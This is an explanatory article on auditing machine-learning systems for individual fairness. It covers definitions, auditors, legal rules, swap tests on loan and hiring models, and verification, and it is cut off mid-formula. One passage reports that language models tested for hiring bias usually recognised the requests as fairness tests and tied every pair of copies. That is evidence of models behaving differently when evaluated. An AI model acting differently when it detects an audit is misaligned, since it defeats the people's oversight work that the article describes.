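# Auditing machine-learning decisions for individual fairness: who audits, how judgements are gathered and how they are combined

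## What is individual fairness, and what counts as a violation?

Individual fairness is the principle that people who are similar for the purpose of a decision, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a place at a university, should receive similar decisions. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) gave this principle the mathematical form that computer scientists now use to examine machine-learning systems. Auditing for individual fairness means searching for pairs of people whose decisions differ more than the differences between them justify.

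Suppose Ana and Ben apply to the same bank for the same loan. They have similar incomes, have been employed for about the same length of time, and have each missed one credit-card payment in five years. The bank's software gives Ana an 80% chance of approval and Ben a 40% chance. A loan officer comparing their applications would want to know why their chances differ so much.

### From unease to a formula

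The bank's decision rule is its *policy*. It assigns each person a *score* between 0 and 1, which is the probability of a favourable decision. Ana's score is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.4. The *similarity distance*, written d(x, x′), measures how much two people differ in ways relevant to the decision, from 0 (no relevant difference) to 1. The distance depends on the task, so two people who are nearly alike as borrowers may be far apart as candidates for a lifeguard job. In this example, Ana and Ben are 0.1 apart as borrowers.

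Dwork and colleagues require, for every pair of people x and y, that

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

M(x) is the set of probabilities that the policy gives person x over the possible outcomes, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. One standard choice for D is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each outcome. Ana has 0.8 for yes and 0.2 for no, and Ben has 0.4 and 0.6, so D is half of (0.4 + 0.4), or 0.4. With only two outcomes, D is the gap between the scores. Mathematicians call the fairness requirement a Lipschitz condition, which means that two people's scores may differ by no more than the people themselves do.

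Work on auditing adds an allowance called *slack*, or alpha. Bechavod and Roth (2022), in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, and Bechavod (2024), in *Monotone Individual Fairness*, both define a *violation* as a pair (x, x′) for which

score(x) − score(x′) > d(x, x′) + alpha.

With alpha at 0.1, the bank may separate Ana and Ben by up to 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The actual gap is 0.4, so the pair is a violation and exceeds the limit by 0.2. With an alpha of 0.3, the limit would be 0.4 and the same pair would pass, because a violation requires a gap larger than the limit. Bechavod describes alpha as a way to trade off accuracy and fairness, with smaller values giving stricter constraints. The slack also has a technical purpose, because an algorithm that starts without knowing the distance cannot avoid every tiny overshoot. Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Online Learning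 with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, therefore set out to limit only the significant ones.

The order of the pair matters in the formula. The pair (Ana, Ben) gives a difference of 0.4, while (Ben, Ana) gives −0.4, which is too low to be a violation. The first person named in a violation is therefore the one with the higher score. Bechavod points out that an auditor need not report the order, since anyone who knows the two scores can work it out. An algorithm that corrects the policy has to bring the two scores closer together, and it needs the order to determine which to lower and which to raise. The formula doesn't specify how much to change each score. Raising Ben's to 0.6 would remove the violation, and so would lowering Ana's to 0.6.

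### Why scores and not plain yes or no

Many lenders would rather use a cutoff, such as approving everyone with a credit score of 650 or more. Applicants with scores of 649 and 650 are almost identical as borrowers, but their approval probabilities are 0 and 1, a difference that exceeds any modest slack.

Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) proved in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* that moving the cutoff does not help. If people's features vary continuously, any fixed rule that approves some people and refuses others will give opposite decisions to some pairs who are almost identical. Choosing at random among several fixed rules can make this happen less often but cannot prevent it. With ten equally likely rules, some near-identical pair still gets opposite decisions at least one time in ten. A real pool of applicants is finite, so a cutoff might fall in a gap with nobody close on either side,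 but a bank with thousands of customers can hardly rely on that.

Letting applicants raise their credit scores, for example by paying off a card, only moves the point at which similar applicants are treated differently, as Zuo and Khalili (2026) showed in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*. In their model, people raise their scores when they find it worthwhile. If the cutoff is 650 and nobody finds it worthwhile to gain more than 30 points, everyone from 620 up gets the loan, while the person at 619 does not try and gets nothing. They propose drawing the cutoff at random from a wide enough range. If credit score is the only feature and one extra point may change the chance of approval by at most one percentage point, no one-point stretch of the range may hold more than 1% of the probability, so the range must span at least 100 points.

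Wu and colleagues note that when decisions are random, the same person may apply twice and get two different answers, which also offends most people's sense of fairness. Similar chances don't guarantee similar outcomes either. If Ana and Ben both had a score of 0.5 and the bank tossed a separate coin for each, they would get different decisions half the time, and this would not count as a violation.

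Using the same random number for every applicant solves some of these problems. The bank draws one number between 0 and 1, keeps it, and approves everyone whose score is at least that high. People with equal scores then always get the same decision, and so does anyone who applies again with the same score. Ana and Ben, at their original scores of 0.8 and 0.4, get different decisions only if the number falls between their scores, which happens 40% of the time. However, the bank can't predict as well how many people it will approve. If nearly all its applicants score about 0.5, it will approve almost everyone or almost no one. Once the number is fixed, the policy is also a cutoff again, so two people with nearly equal scores can still get different decisions.

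### What group fairness leaves open

Most research on fairness in machine learning uses *group fairness* instead. This requires a chosen statistic, such as the approval rate or the rate of wrongful refusals, to be about equal across a few groups, usually defined by race or sex. Nobody has to decide how alike two people are, which Gillen and colleagues consider a large part of the reason group definitions dominate the literature.

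The weakness is that group averages can hide large differences between similar people. Suppose Ana lives in Eastside and Ben in Westside, and each neighbourhood has one other applicant, who scores 0.4 in Eastside and 0.8 in Westside. Both neighbourhoods then average 0.6, which is exact parity, but Ana's and Ben's scores still differ by 0.4 when their files differ by only 0.1. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, points out that a person with a bad result can conclude little from a group statistic, only that either someone in another group also did badly or someone in their own group did well.

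Group averages can also hide deliberate abuse. Dwork and colleagues describe firms whose auditors check that enough minority candidates get interviews. Such a firm can pass the audit by inviting weaker minority candidates, then cite their poor performance as grounds for hiring none. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, discuss a case without ill will, in which software misses disease in chest X-rays of patients from under-served groups. Raising the estimated probability of pneumonia for every member of such a group would even out the numbers between groups, but each patient needs a correct reading of her own X-ray.

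Individual fairness does not guarantee group parity. Dwork and colleagues showed that when d is a true metric with values up to 1, the largest difference in average scores that an individually fair policy can produce between two groups equals the *earthmover distance* between them. This is the least average distance that members of one group would have to be shifted for the group to match the other. In their loan example, a minority makes up a tenth of the population, and 90% of its members have low credit scores, against 10% of everyone else. If low-credit and high-credit people are at distance 1 from each other and at distance 0 among themselves, matching the groups means shifting 80% of the minority by a distance of 1. A policy that approves all high-credit applicants and no others contains no violation, even though it approves 10% of the minority and 90% of the majority. Whether that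 gap is acceptable depends on whether the distance can be trusted, which the formula does not show.

Some versions of the standard fall between the two. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, observe that a policy with no violations among the people in its training data may still produce violations among new people. They therefore require only that all but a small share of randomly drawn pairs pass. This protects every sufficiently large group on average, including groups that nobody listed in advance, but it can leave a single person or a very small group unprotected.

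### The same score for everyone

A bank that gives every applicant a score of 0.6, or refuses everyone, commits no violation, however the distance between applicants is measured. Rothblum and Yona, like Dwork and colleagues, acknowledge this and conclude that fairness in this sense means little without accuracy. The task is then to find the most accurate policy that satisfies the fairness constraint. When the distance is known and the set of people is finite, this is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

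In the example of Ana and Ben, the fairness constraint increases the expected errors. Suppose that Ana would repay and Ben would default, and count the expected errors as the chance of refusing Ana plus the chance of approving Ben. Giving both the same score s produces (1 − s) + s = 1 expected error. The bank's own scores produce 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. A policy without a violation can separate the two scores by at most 0.2, so its expected errors are at least 0.8. The best fair policy therefore makes fewer errors than a constant score but more than the bank's unfair scores. It makes more than the bank's because the distance treats Ana and Ben as nearly alike, although their outcomes differ.

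The trivial solution guarantees that at least one fair policy always exists, so researchers can always measure an algorithm against the best fair policy. It also supports Fleisher's argument in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021) that similar treatment is not enough for fairness. A bank that turns everybody away for no reason treats them all alike, but it is hard to call fair. Requiring accuracy rules out that bank, but only because refusing good borrowers counts as an error.

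### The missing distance

The discussion so far has assumed that d = 0.1, but in practice somebody has to supply that number. Dwork and colleagues counted this among the hardest parts of their proposal. They imagined that a regulator or a civil rights organisation would provide the distance, and that it would be public and open to revision. Eight years later, Ilvento still called the need to construct a distance "the most significant barrier" to using the idea, and in 2026 Olson and colleagues described it as the bottleneck that has prevented wide adoption. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (2026) reports that audits commonly compare people who are neighbours in the recorded data instead. This substitute still assumes which recorded differences should count and by how much.

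Specifying the distance between every two people is hard partly because there are so many pairs. A thousand applicants form 499,500. It is also hard because people do not think in such numbers. Few loan officers could say whether Ana and Ben are 0.1 or 0.15 apart, let alone stay consistent over hundreds of cases. Researchers have built methods that estimate the distance from simpler questions, which may ease both problems.

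The moral side of defining a distance is harder. Dwork and colleagues mention credit scores as a distance already in use, but a credit score measures the likelihood of repayment, which is what the bank wants to predict anyway. Gillen and colleagues point out that a society may want fairness to conflict with prediction, for example by discounting differences that people cannot change, such as age or race, or by making up for past discrimination. Fleisher goes further, arguing that someone must make moral judgements before any distance can exist. He also argues that for many tasks the values involved cannot be put on one scale, in which case more data would not produce a distance.

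Gillen and colleagues proposed a method that does not require anyone to write down the distance. It relies on an *auditor*, a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but cannot state the distance behind the judgement. The auditor looks at the people and their scores and points to the pairs that seem wrong. Each such *objection* gives a little numerical information about the distance. If an auditor with an alpha of 0.1 objects to Ana's 0.8 and Ben's 0.4, the auditor's implicit distance for the pair must be below 0.3. If the auditor examines the pair and does not object, the distance is 0.3 or more. An algorithm can learn from a stream of such reports.

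Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2020), in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, warn that the auditor's judgements may not fit any true metric. An auditor might put Ana and Ben 0.1 apart, and Ben and a third applicant, Carla, 0.1 apart, yet put Ana and Carla 0.5 apart. Under a true metric, that last distance could be at most 0.2. Bechavod and colleagues therefore assume only that the distance is never negative and is the same in both directions.

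A reported pair is also practical as evidence. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, argue that any failure of individual fairness should leave finite evidence, and a reported pair consists of just two files and two scores. The bank can examine this evidence and may well dispute it, because the distance between the two people is now the auditor's own judgement. An auditor who places Ana and Ben 0.1 apart will find that their scores violate individual fairness, while a colleague who places them 0.35 apart will allow a difference of up to 0.45 and find no violation.

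## Who can act as the auditor?

To object to Ana's score of 0.8 and Ben's 0.4, an auditor must see both files and scores and know enough about lending to say that the files are alike. Few people can do all of that. Bank staff and regulators see the most, while the applicants, who have the most at stake, usually see only their own case.

| Auditor | What they can see | What they know | What may bias them |
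|---|---|---|---|
| Domain expert, such as a senior loan officer | Both files and both scores, if the bank allows it | Which differences matter for repayment | Habits of the trade, loyalty to the bank, and a hand in the past decisions that trained the software |
| Hired outside auditor | Whatever the bank discloses | Statistics and audit methods, often less about lending | The bank pays the fee and can hire someone else next year |
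| Regulator | All the bank's records, where the law gives access | The law, and the practice of many banks | Political priorities, and a preference for what is easy to prove |
| Lay panel | Summaries that the organisers prepare | Ordinary moral views, little about lending | Stereotypes, and the wording of the summaries |
| Affected person | Their own file and decision | Circumstances missing from the file | The wish for a better result |

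Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) report in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* that AI specialists and regulators do most fairness auditing today. These auditors typically choose a protected feature such as gender, a standard metric and a threshold, so they rarely need to compare two people's files.

Access matters more for individual fairness than for group rates. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) models an outside auditor who sees only the data that the firm discloses, and a supervisory authority that can examine all of the firm's data. In this model, the firm picks its sample so that the group rates look good. Hiding an unfair pair is even easier, since the bank only has to leave out Ben's file. Even a random sample leaves out most pairs. If the bank hands over a random tenth of its files, the chance that both Ana's and Ben's are among them is about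 one in a hundred. The auditor could still estimate how common violations are, but would probably never find this one.

Full access to the files may not be enough either. Ilvento gives the example of a college applicant who spent a year away from school. A year of illness means something very different from a year's suspension, and the file may not say which it was, although the applicant knows. Ilvento suggests letting auditors ask for more information, but expects this to be expensive.

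An applicant usually cannot see the other person's file. Telukunta and Nadendla (2020), in *On the Identification of Fair Auditors to Evaluate Recommender Systems*, discuss one exception, a customer who complained that the Apple Card gave him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although their profiles were similar. A married couple can compare their limits, but Ana and Ben have probably never met, and neither will learn how the bank scored the other unless many applicants pool their complaints.

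### What the theory assumes

Ilvento calls her auditor a "human fairness arbiter". This is a fair-minded person with no explicit biases or arbitrary preferences, who answers honestly and knows enough about the task to tell who resembles whom. Her main results rest on three further simplifications:

- There is only one arbiter, or all the arbiters agree on every question.
- The arbiter's opinions do not change while she is answering.
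- Her answers fit together. If she says that Ana is closer to Ben than to Carla, the distances she gives must show the same order.

Ilvento also gives a relaxed version in which the arbiter may say that two distances are "too close to call" and the numbers she gives may be off by a limited amount. If that amount is 0.05, an arbiter whose true distance for Ana and Ben is 0.1 might answer anything from 0.05 to 0.15. With a slack of 0.1, the limit would be at most 0.25, so the actual gap of 0.4 would still be a violation. The three simplifications still apply.

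She leaves the question of where to find such a person to philosophy and public policy. She asks whether historically disadvantaged groups should choose some of the arbiters, and whether candidates should have to pass a test for bias. Someone with no explicit bias may still have an implicit one, so she proposes a partial check. The system asks the arbiter whether a feature such as gender should affect a particular judgement. If the arbiter says no, the system asks other arbiters for that judgement with the gender hidden or changed. If their answers differ from the first arbiter's, gender may have influenced the first arbiter after all.

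Later work requires much less of the auditor. Gillen and colleagues needed one who could identify every unfair pair and whose judgements followed one particular family of distance formulas. Bechavod and colleagues need her to report only one unfair pair per round of decisions, and she may pick any if there are several. Her implicit distance may even change from one round to the next. An auditor who puts Ana and Ben 0.1 apart on Monday and 0.35 apart on Tuesday violates Ilvento's second simplification, but the algorithm of Bechavod and colleagues can still work with her. Their guarantee weakens as her standards shift, though, because it compares the algorithm with the best policy that would have passed in every round, and fewer accurate policies do.

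The first of two remaining problems is attention. Even this weaker auditor must report a pair whenever an unfair one exists, which with a hundred applicants means checking 4,950 pairs. If she reports nothing, the algorithm treats every pair as approved, even if she stopped after checking fifty. Bechavod's version requires still more work, because the auditor must give a verdict on every pair. Software that narrows the search would help.

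The other problem is that the theory allows prejudiced auditors, whom Ilvento would exclude, because it requires only that distances be symmetric and never negative. Someone who considers every applicant from Eastside to be far from every applicant from Westside meets both conditions. That auditor would never object when the bank favours one neighbourhood, and the algorithm would learn to satisfy her. Bechavod and Roth respond by replacing the single auditor with a panel. They argue that the people concerned may never agree on one person to trust, but can more easily agree on a representative group. The problem then becomes how to choose the panel, which people can at least negotiate.

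### Judging one case at a time

In the 2020 paper and in *Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions* (2021), Telukunta and Nadendla have the auditor judge people one at a time rather than in pairs. They start from a philosophical distinction between comparative justice, which concerns how one person fares next to another, and non-comparative justice, which means treating each person as they deserve, whatever happens to anyone else. Their auditor reads one file, decides what score she would have given, and objects if the system's score is too far from hers. Auditing 100 applicants therefore takes 100 judgements, and nobody has to estimate how alike two people are.

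The auditor gives person x a score f(x), and the system gives a score g(x). The system is *non-comparatively fair* if these scores differ by less than a tolerance ε (epsilon) for every person. Telukunta and Nadendla connect this to a version of individual fairness with a fixed cutoff, in which two people count as similar if the distance between them is at most κ (kappa). The auditor is individually fair if her scores for similar people differ by at most δ (delta). Telukunta and Nadendla's first proposition is that if a system is within ε of such an auditor, its scores for similar people differ by at most 2ε + δ.

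The proof uses the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. To get from the system's score for one person to its score for the other, go by way of the auditor's two scores:

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ |g(x) − f(x)| + |f(x) − f(x′)| + |f(x′) − g(x′)| < ε + δ + ε.

Suppose the auditor would have given Ana 0.65 and Ben 0.6. The bank's 0.8 for Ana differs from the auditor's score by 0.15, and its 0.4 for Ben differs by 0.2. The auditor's two scores differ by 0.05. These three differences add up to 0.4, which is the gap between the bank's two scores. The triangle inequality is applied to scores rather than to people, so the argument works even if the auditor's sense of who is similar does not form a true metric.

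Because of the factor of two, an auditor who judges one case at a time can miss a violation that she would notice if she compared the two files. If she accepts any score within 0.1 of her own, the bank could give Ana 0.74 and Ben 0.51, and she would object to neither score, even though the gap of 0.23 exceeds the limit of 0.2 for this pair.

The method also passes on the auditor's faults. Telukunta and Nadendla's second proposition is that if the auditor's judgements separate two similar people by more than δ, a system within ε of those judgements separates them by more than δ − 2ε. If an auditor scores two near-identical borrowers 0.5 apart and a bank's scores stay within 0.1 of hers, the bank's scores for the two will differ by at least 0.3.

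Telukunta and Nadendla go further in the 2020 paper and argue that a system can be individually fair only if it is non-comparatively fair with respect to a fair auditor. This is wrong for scores between 0 and 1. If the auditor would give every applicant 0.9 and the bank gives everyone 0.5, they disagree about every case, but the bank treats all applicants alike. The proof assumes a disagreement larger than any number, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 1. They illustrate their claim with the Apple Card complaint, but that case looks unfair because of the comparison between husband and wife, which doesn't require an auditor's opinion about the right credit limit.

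Telukunta and Nadendla acknowledge in the 2021 paper that the first proposition is of little use for yes-or-no decisions. They count yes as 1 and no as 0 and set ε to 1, so the bound is at least 2. Two decisions cannot differ by more than 1, so every system passes. They therefore tested individual fairness on scores from 1 to 10, using rules they had written themselves in place of human auditors.

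### How consistent are real judges?

*On Learning and Enforcing Latent Assessment Models using Binary Feedback* (Telukunta and Nadendla, 2022) introduced people as auditors, reusing answers that Julia Dressel and Hany Farid had collected from 400 crowd workers. The workers read short descriptions of defendants that gave details such as age, sex and criminal record, and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The 1,000 defendants came from records of COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool that Florida courts have used. Dressel and Farid divided them into 20 sets of 50, and each worker saw one set.

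Telukunta and Nadendla grouped similar defendants into clusters and checked whether each worker gave everyone in a cluster the same prediction. No worker did so in every cluster, but most did in 80–90% of them.

It is hard to say how bad this is, because the clusters could understate or overstate workers' consistency. In the same paper's simulations, defendants share a cluster if they have the same sex, race, type of charge, age band and band of prior offences, and the top band for prior offences is "more than 3". If the clusters for the human data used the same bands, a worker who distinguished between four prior offences and twenty would count as inconsistent, though many people would call that good judgement. However, a cluster with only one defendant always counts as consistent, and spreading 50 defendants over many clusters will produce a lot of single-member clusters. Telukunta and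 Nadendla do not say whether they removed them.

A simple statistical model could predict the answers of 249 of the 400 workers with more than 80% accuracy. Most workers therefore seem to have followed a fairly regular rule, with occasional departures, rather than answering at random.

Even occasional departures are a problem for non-comparative auditing, because the first proposition is informative only if the auditor treats similar people alike. When a worker predicts "yes" for one defendant and "no" for a similar one, the gap between them is 1, the largest possible, and the bound again excludes nothing. The result also casts some doubt on Ilvento's assumption that an arbiter's answers are consistent with one another, although she would ask different questions. It matters less for the auditor of Bechavod and colleagues, whose judgements may change between rounds.

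The experiment leaves the main question open, however, because the workers predicted crimes and did not judge whether the difference between two defendants' scores was fair. They were also lay people. Experienced judges or loan officers might be more consistent, though perhaps only because they share a prejudice.

### What affected people choose

Luo and colleagues studied people who might be subject to machine-learning decisions. They recruited 18 members of the public with no training in AI, 10 women and 8 men, through a university's postings and social media. Their average age was 31, and 11 had a master's degree. Twelve had previously been approved for a loan, and five had no experience with loans.

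Each participant spent about 95 minutes on a credit-rating model built from a standard set of 1,000 German loan records. The researchers explained the model and its 20 features to participants and asked what fairness meant to them. They then presented eight standard fairness metrics as examples, six for groups and two for individuals. Participants used a software tool to turn their own ideas into measurable criteria, and the researchers programmed any criteria the tool could not express.

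The 18 participants produced 47 criteria:

| Kind of criterion | Criteria | Participants | Individual or group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about which features the model may use, and how heavily | 18 | 12 | Neither directly |
| One existing metric | 15 | 8 | Depends on the metric |
| Several existing metrics combined | 8 | 6 | At least three combine both |
| A new metric for outcomes | 6 | 5 | Three compare groups, three use an overall error rate |

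Luo and colleagues sorted the criteria by how participants had built them, and did not count how many were individual or group criteria. Individual criteria could only be among the 23 that used existing metrics, so they made up at most about half of the total. Some participants clearly had individual fairness in mind. One said that people with similar characteristics should get the same treatment, and chose a metric called Consistency, which measures that. Another required the model both to make the same prediction for two applicants who were identical except for gender and to approve men and women at equal rates.

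The rules about features are more closely related to individual fairness than they appear. In a simple model like this one, giving gender a weight of zero means that two applicants who differ only in gender get the same score. Several participants said that owning a telephone should not count, which in effect means that it should add nothing to the distance between two borrowers. People who could never put a number on that distance can apparently still say which features to leave out of it.

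The participants also wanted to protect people the usual audits overlook. Of the 15 criteria that used one existing metric, only two concerned a protected feature, one age and the other gender. One participant, for example, asked whether the model recognised creditworthy unskilled workers as well as it recognised creditworthy people in other jobs.

Participants showed less self-interest than might be expected. Thirteen considered what biases other people might face, while five drew on their own disadvantages, such as being an immigrant. But the researchers deliberately gave no one a personal credit rating, because earlier research had found that people think a system fairer when it favours them. The model had never refused these participants anything, so Ben, who wanted the loan, may see things differently. Participants also wrote general criteria rather than searching for unfair pairs, so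 the study shows that lay people can help define a standard, but not that they can spot violations of it.

### What the law requires

Neither of two prominent laws on automated decisions requires anyone to look for unfair pairs. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the auditor can complete the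 audit without comparing any two applicants.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's client alert, predicts that the department will be more aggressive in its enforcement in general. Stricter enforcement of Local Law 144 would produce more audits of group rates.

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act lets individuals demand an explanation of some decisions made about them. The right covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, including those for credit scoring and hiring, and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must believe that the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

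The article was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but its start date is now less clear. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported that month that the new dates were December 2, 2027, for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and August 2, 2028. A bank may argue that it owes no explanation before the 2027 date. Once the right applies, Ben could learn what part the software played in his refusal and what counted against him. He would still have no right to see Ana's file or score, and without them he cannot show that the bank treated a similar borrower better.

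## Which violations can software find without a human judge?

Software can compare all 4,950 pairs among a hundred applicants in a fraction of a second, so the number of pairs people can review no longer limits an audit. But software cannot tell which applicants are similar for the purpose of a loan. Someone must first supply a rule for deciding that, and the software can find only violations of that rule.

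Under the narrowest rule in common use, two people are similar only if their files are identical except for a protected attribute, such as sex or race. Few people would dispute a violation of this rule, but it excludes Ana and Ben, whose incomes are similar but not equal. Under a looser rule, people are similar if they are close in selected features, for example if their incomes are within $2,000 of each other and they have missed the same number of payments. This rule could include Ana and Ben, but someone has to choose the features and the margins.

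Another option is to compute a distance from data. Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference for individual fairness*, trained two simple models to predict people's sex and race from the rest of their files. Their distance ignores the combinations of features that these models rely on, so two people who differ only in those combinations are at distance 0. Researchers can also learn a distance from people's judgements of similarity, but this requires human judges.

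### Swapping an attribute

In the simplest technique, which applies the narrowest rule, the auditor copies a person's file, changes the protected attribute, runs the policy on both versions and compares the scores. She needs only permission to submit files, not access to the policy's inner workings.

Suppose Ben is 61. The auditor changes only his age, to 45, and his score rises from 0.4 to 0.65. Age should not matter, so the distance between the two versions is 0, and with a slack of 0.1 their scores may differ by at most 0.1. The gap of 0.25 is therefore a violation. It also explains much of the original complaint, since the younger Ben would be only 0.15 below Ana's 0.8, within the limit of 0.2 for that pair. If his score had risen only to 0.42, the auditor would have found no violation by changing his age, and the violation between Ana and Ben would have had some other cause.

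*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) tests every decision a system makes by changing the person's protected features and running the model again. The experiments used no hiring data. The main dataset was Adult, a collection of US census records, with an income above $50,000 standing in for "advance to the next round". A second dataset came from COMPAS. Barach trained a scoring model on all the features in Adult, including sex, race and whether the person was 40 or over, and tested it on 14,653 people. For each person, the audit changed all three protected features to the values of the supposedly advantaged groups and flagged the decision if the new score fell on the other side of the cutoff. One woman scored 28.1 points and was rejected. With her protected features changed, she scored 66.3 and advanced.

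The swap changed 8.0% of the decisions. Only 0.9%, about 130 people, changed from rejection to approval, so roughly 7% changed from approval to rejection. Giving everyone the advantaged groups' values should never turn an approval into a rejection. The likely explanation is age, because the audit counts the over-40s as disadvantaged, but older people tend to earn more, so a model trained on income probably favours them.

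Barach then tested how well the size of the score change identifies the changed decisions. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen changed decision ranks above a randomly chosen unchanged one, which would be 50% for random guessing. Ranking by the size of the score change reached 96.3%, compared with 88.3% for closeness to the cutoff and 67.2% for membership of a disadvantaged group. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the swap itself determined which decisions counted as changed. Nobody judged whether any of them was unfair, and an auditor who has run the swap already knows which decisions changed.

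The finding on reviewers' effort has the same problem. Barach calculated what share of all decisions a reviewer would have to read to find a given share of the 130 or so harmed people:

| Harmed people found | Ranked by size of score change | Ranked by group membership |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% of decisions | 32% of decisions |
| 80% | 34% | 57% |
| 90% | 54% | 64% |

Reading decisions in order of how much the swap changed the score greatly reduces the number a reviewer must read to find the first half of the harmed people, but only modestly reduces the number needed to find 90%. The benefit shrinks because some large score changes don't cross the cutoff and some small ones do. A reviewer who read only the rejections that the swap reversed would find every harmed person by reading less than 1% of the decisions. No reviewers took part, so the experiment can't show how long each case would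 take or whether a reviewer would agree that it was unfair.

### Matched résumés

Researchers use the same technique on language models that screen job applicants, usually by changing the name on a résumé. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for real US job postings. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The model saw one candidate at a time and had to decide, yes or no, whether to offer a phone interview.

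The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, accepted candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than candidates with Black names. Every later model either had no significant gap or accepted candidates with Black names more often, by at most 3.01 points.

Those are group averages, in which unfair decisions in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had a gap of only 0.14 points, yet it accepted only the White-named candidate in 871 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 904. Two otherwise identical candidates therefore got different answers in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4%. The figure for GPT-3.5-turbo, which had a clear racial gap, was 5.8%, so the newer model did slightly worse by the standard of individual fairness.

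Race may not explain the different decisions in some of those 1,775 pairs. Gao and colleagues did not compare two names of the same race, and when a model is close to undecided, any small change in the text can change a yes to a no. The cause matters more for a discrimination claim than for individual fairness, under which the different treatment is a violation whatever the cause.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no reliable group differences in five more recent models across 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple testing. They also gave the models four copies of one application side by side, under names of different races. The models ranked the copies equal every time, but they did the same when the copies differed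 only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models usually answered that it was a test of fairness or bias. A tie between obvious copies is therefore poor evidence of how a model ranks real applicants, whose files are never identical.

### Searching for the worst pair

A swap checks one alternative version of each person. Under a looser rule, each person has a vast number of possible neighbours, most of whom are not in the bank's records, so the software has to search for violations. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) distinguishes auditing, which looks for a *witness*, such as a pair that breaks the rule, from verification, which tries to prove that no witness exists.

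Some auditing tools work by trial and error. Aequitas, for example, first samples widely from all possible files and then tries small changes around promising ones. An auditor who can see inside the model has a faster way, the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each feature. Maity and colleagues start from a real person, x₀, and repeatedly take a small step in the direction that most increases

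loss(x) − λ · d(x, x₀)².

The loss measures how poor the model's prediction is. The second term penalizes distance from the original person, and λ (lambda) sets the size of that penalty. After 500 steps in the main experiment, the search reaches a fictitious person who is still similar to the original but for whom the model predicts much worse.

If such a search finds no violation, one may still exist, because the search may have stopped too early or started in the wrong place. A proof has to cover every possible pair, which is easy for a simple formula. Suppose the bank adds 0.01 to the score for each $1,000 of income and 0.03 for each year in the job, and two people count as similar if their incomes are within $2,000, their time in the job is within a year and everything else is equal. Their scores can then differ by at most 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05, so no violation exists if the tolerance is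 0.1.

Neural networks are harder to check because their response to a feature varies from one person to another. Many consist of units that pass on a positive input and otherwise output zero, so each unit is effectively on or off. A verifier sets up two copies of the network, one for each person, requires the two people to be similar, and uses a solver to check whether the outputs can differ by more than the tolerance. Twenty units have more than a million on-off combinations, although a good solver rules out many at once. Given enough time, the solver either finds a violating pair or proves that there isn't one.

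According to Vidal and Ferry, the most direct versions of this method can handle up to a few thousand units, and newer hybrids can handle tens of thousands. A bank's credit model may well be small enough, but a large language model is too big.

### From a search to a verdict

A determined search will probably find, in most models, some pair of similar people who are treated differently. The auditor still has to decide whether the problem is large and whether it could be an accident of her sample. *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness* (Xue, Yurochkin and Sun, 2020) presents a statistical test for this. The auditor measures the model's error rate on people whose outcomes she knows. Software then replaces some of them with similar people, keeping the outcomes fixed, to raise the error rate as much as possible. If the model treats similar people alike, the replacements make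 little difference. To see how much the increase would vary by chance, the software recalculates it on many random resamples of the data.

Xue and colleagues tried the test on a model they had trained on COMPAS records to predict reoffending, counting people as similar if they differed only in race or gender. Replacing people with similar ones raised the error rate by an average of 6 percentage points (the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was 5). The model failed because they allowed an increase of at most 3.65 points, the midpoint of several estimates of the percentage of US prisoners who are innocent. They present this as evidence of bias in COMPAS itself, but they tested their own model, not the tool the courts used.

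That test needs only the model's outputs, but it works only when there is a finite list of possible files, for example when age comes in bands. Maity and colleagues extended the idea to continuous features with their gradient search. For each person they divide the loss after the search by the loss before it, so a ratio of 1 means the search made no difference. They set the limit for the average ratio at 1.25. This is the inverse of 80%, from the US four-fifths rule, under which each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. A model fails if

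S − 1.645 · V/√n > 1.25,

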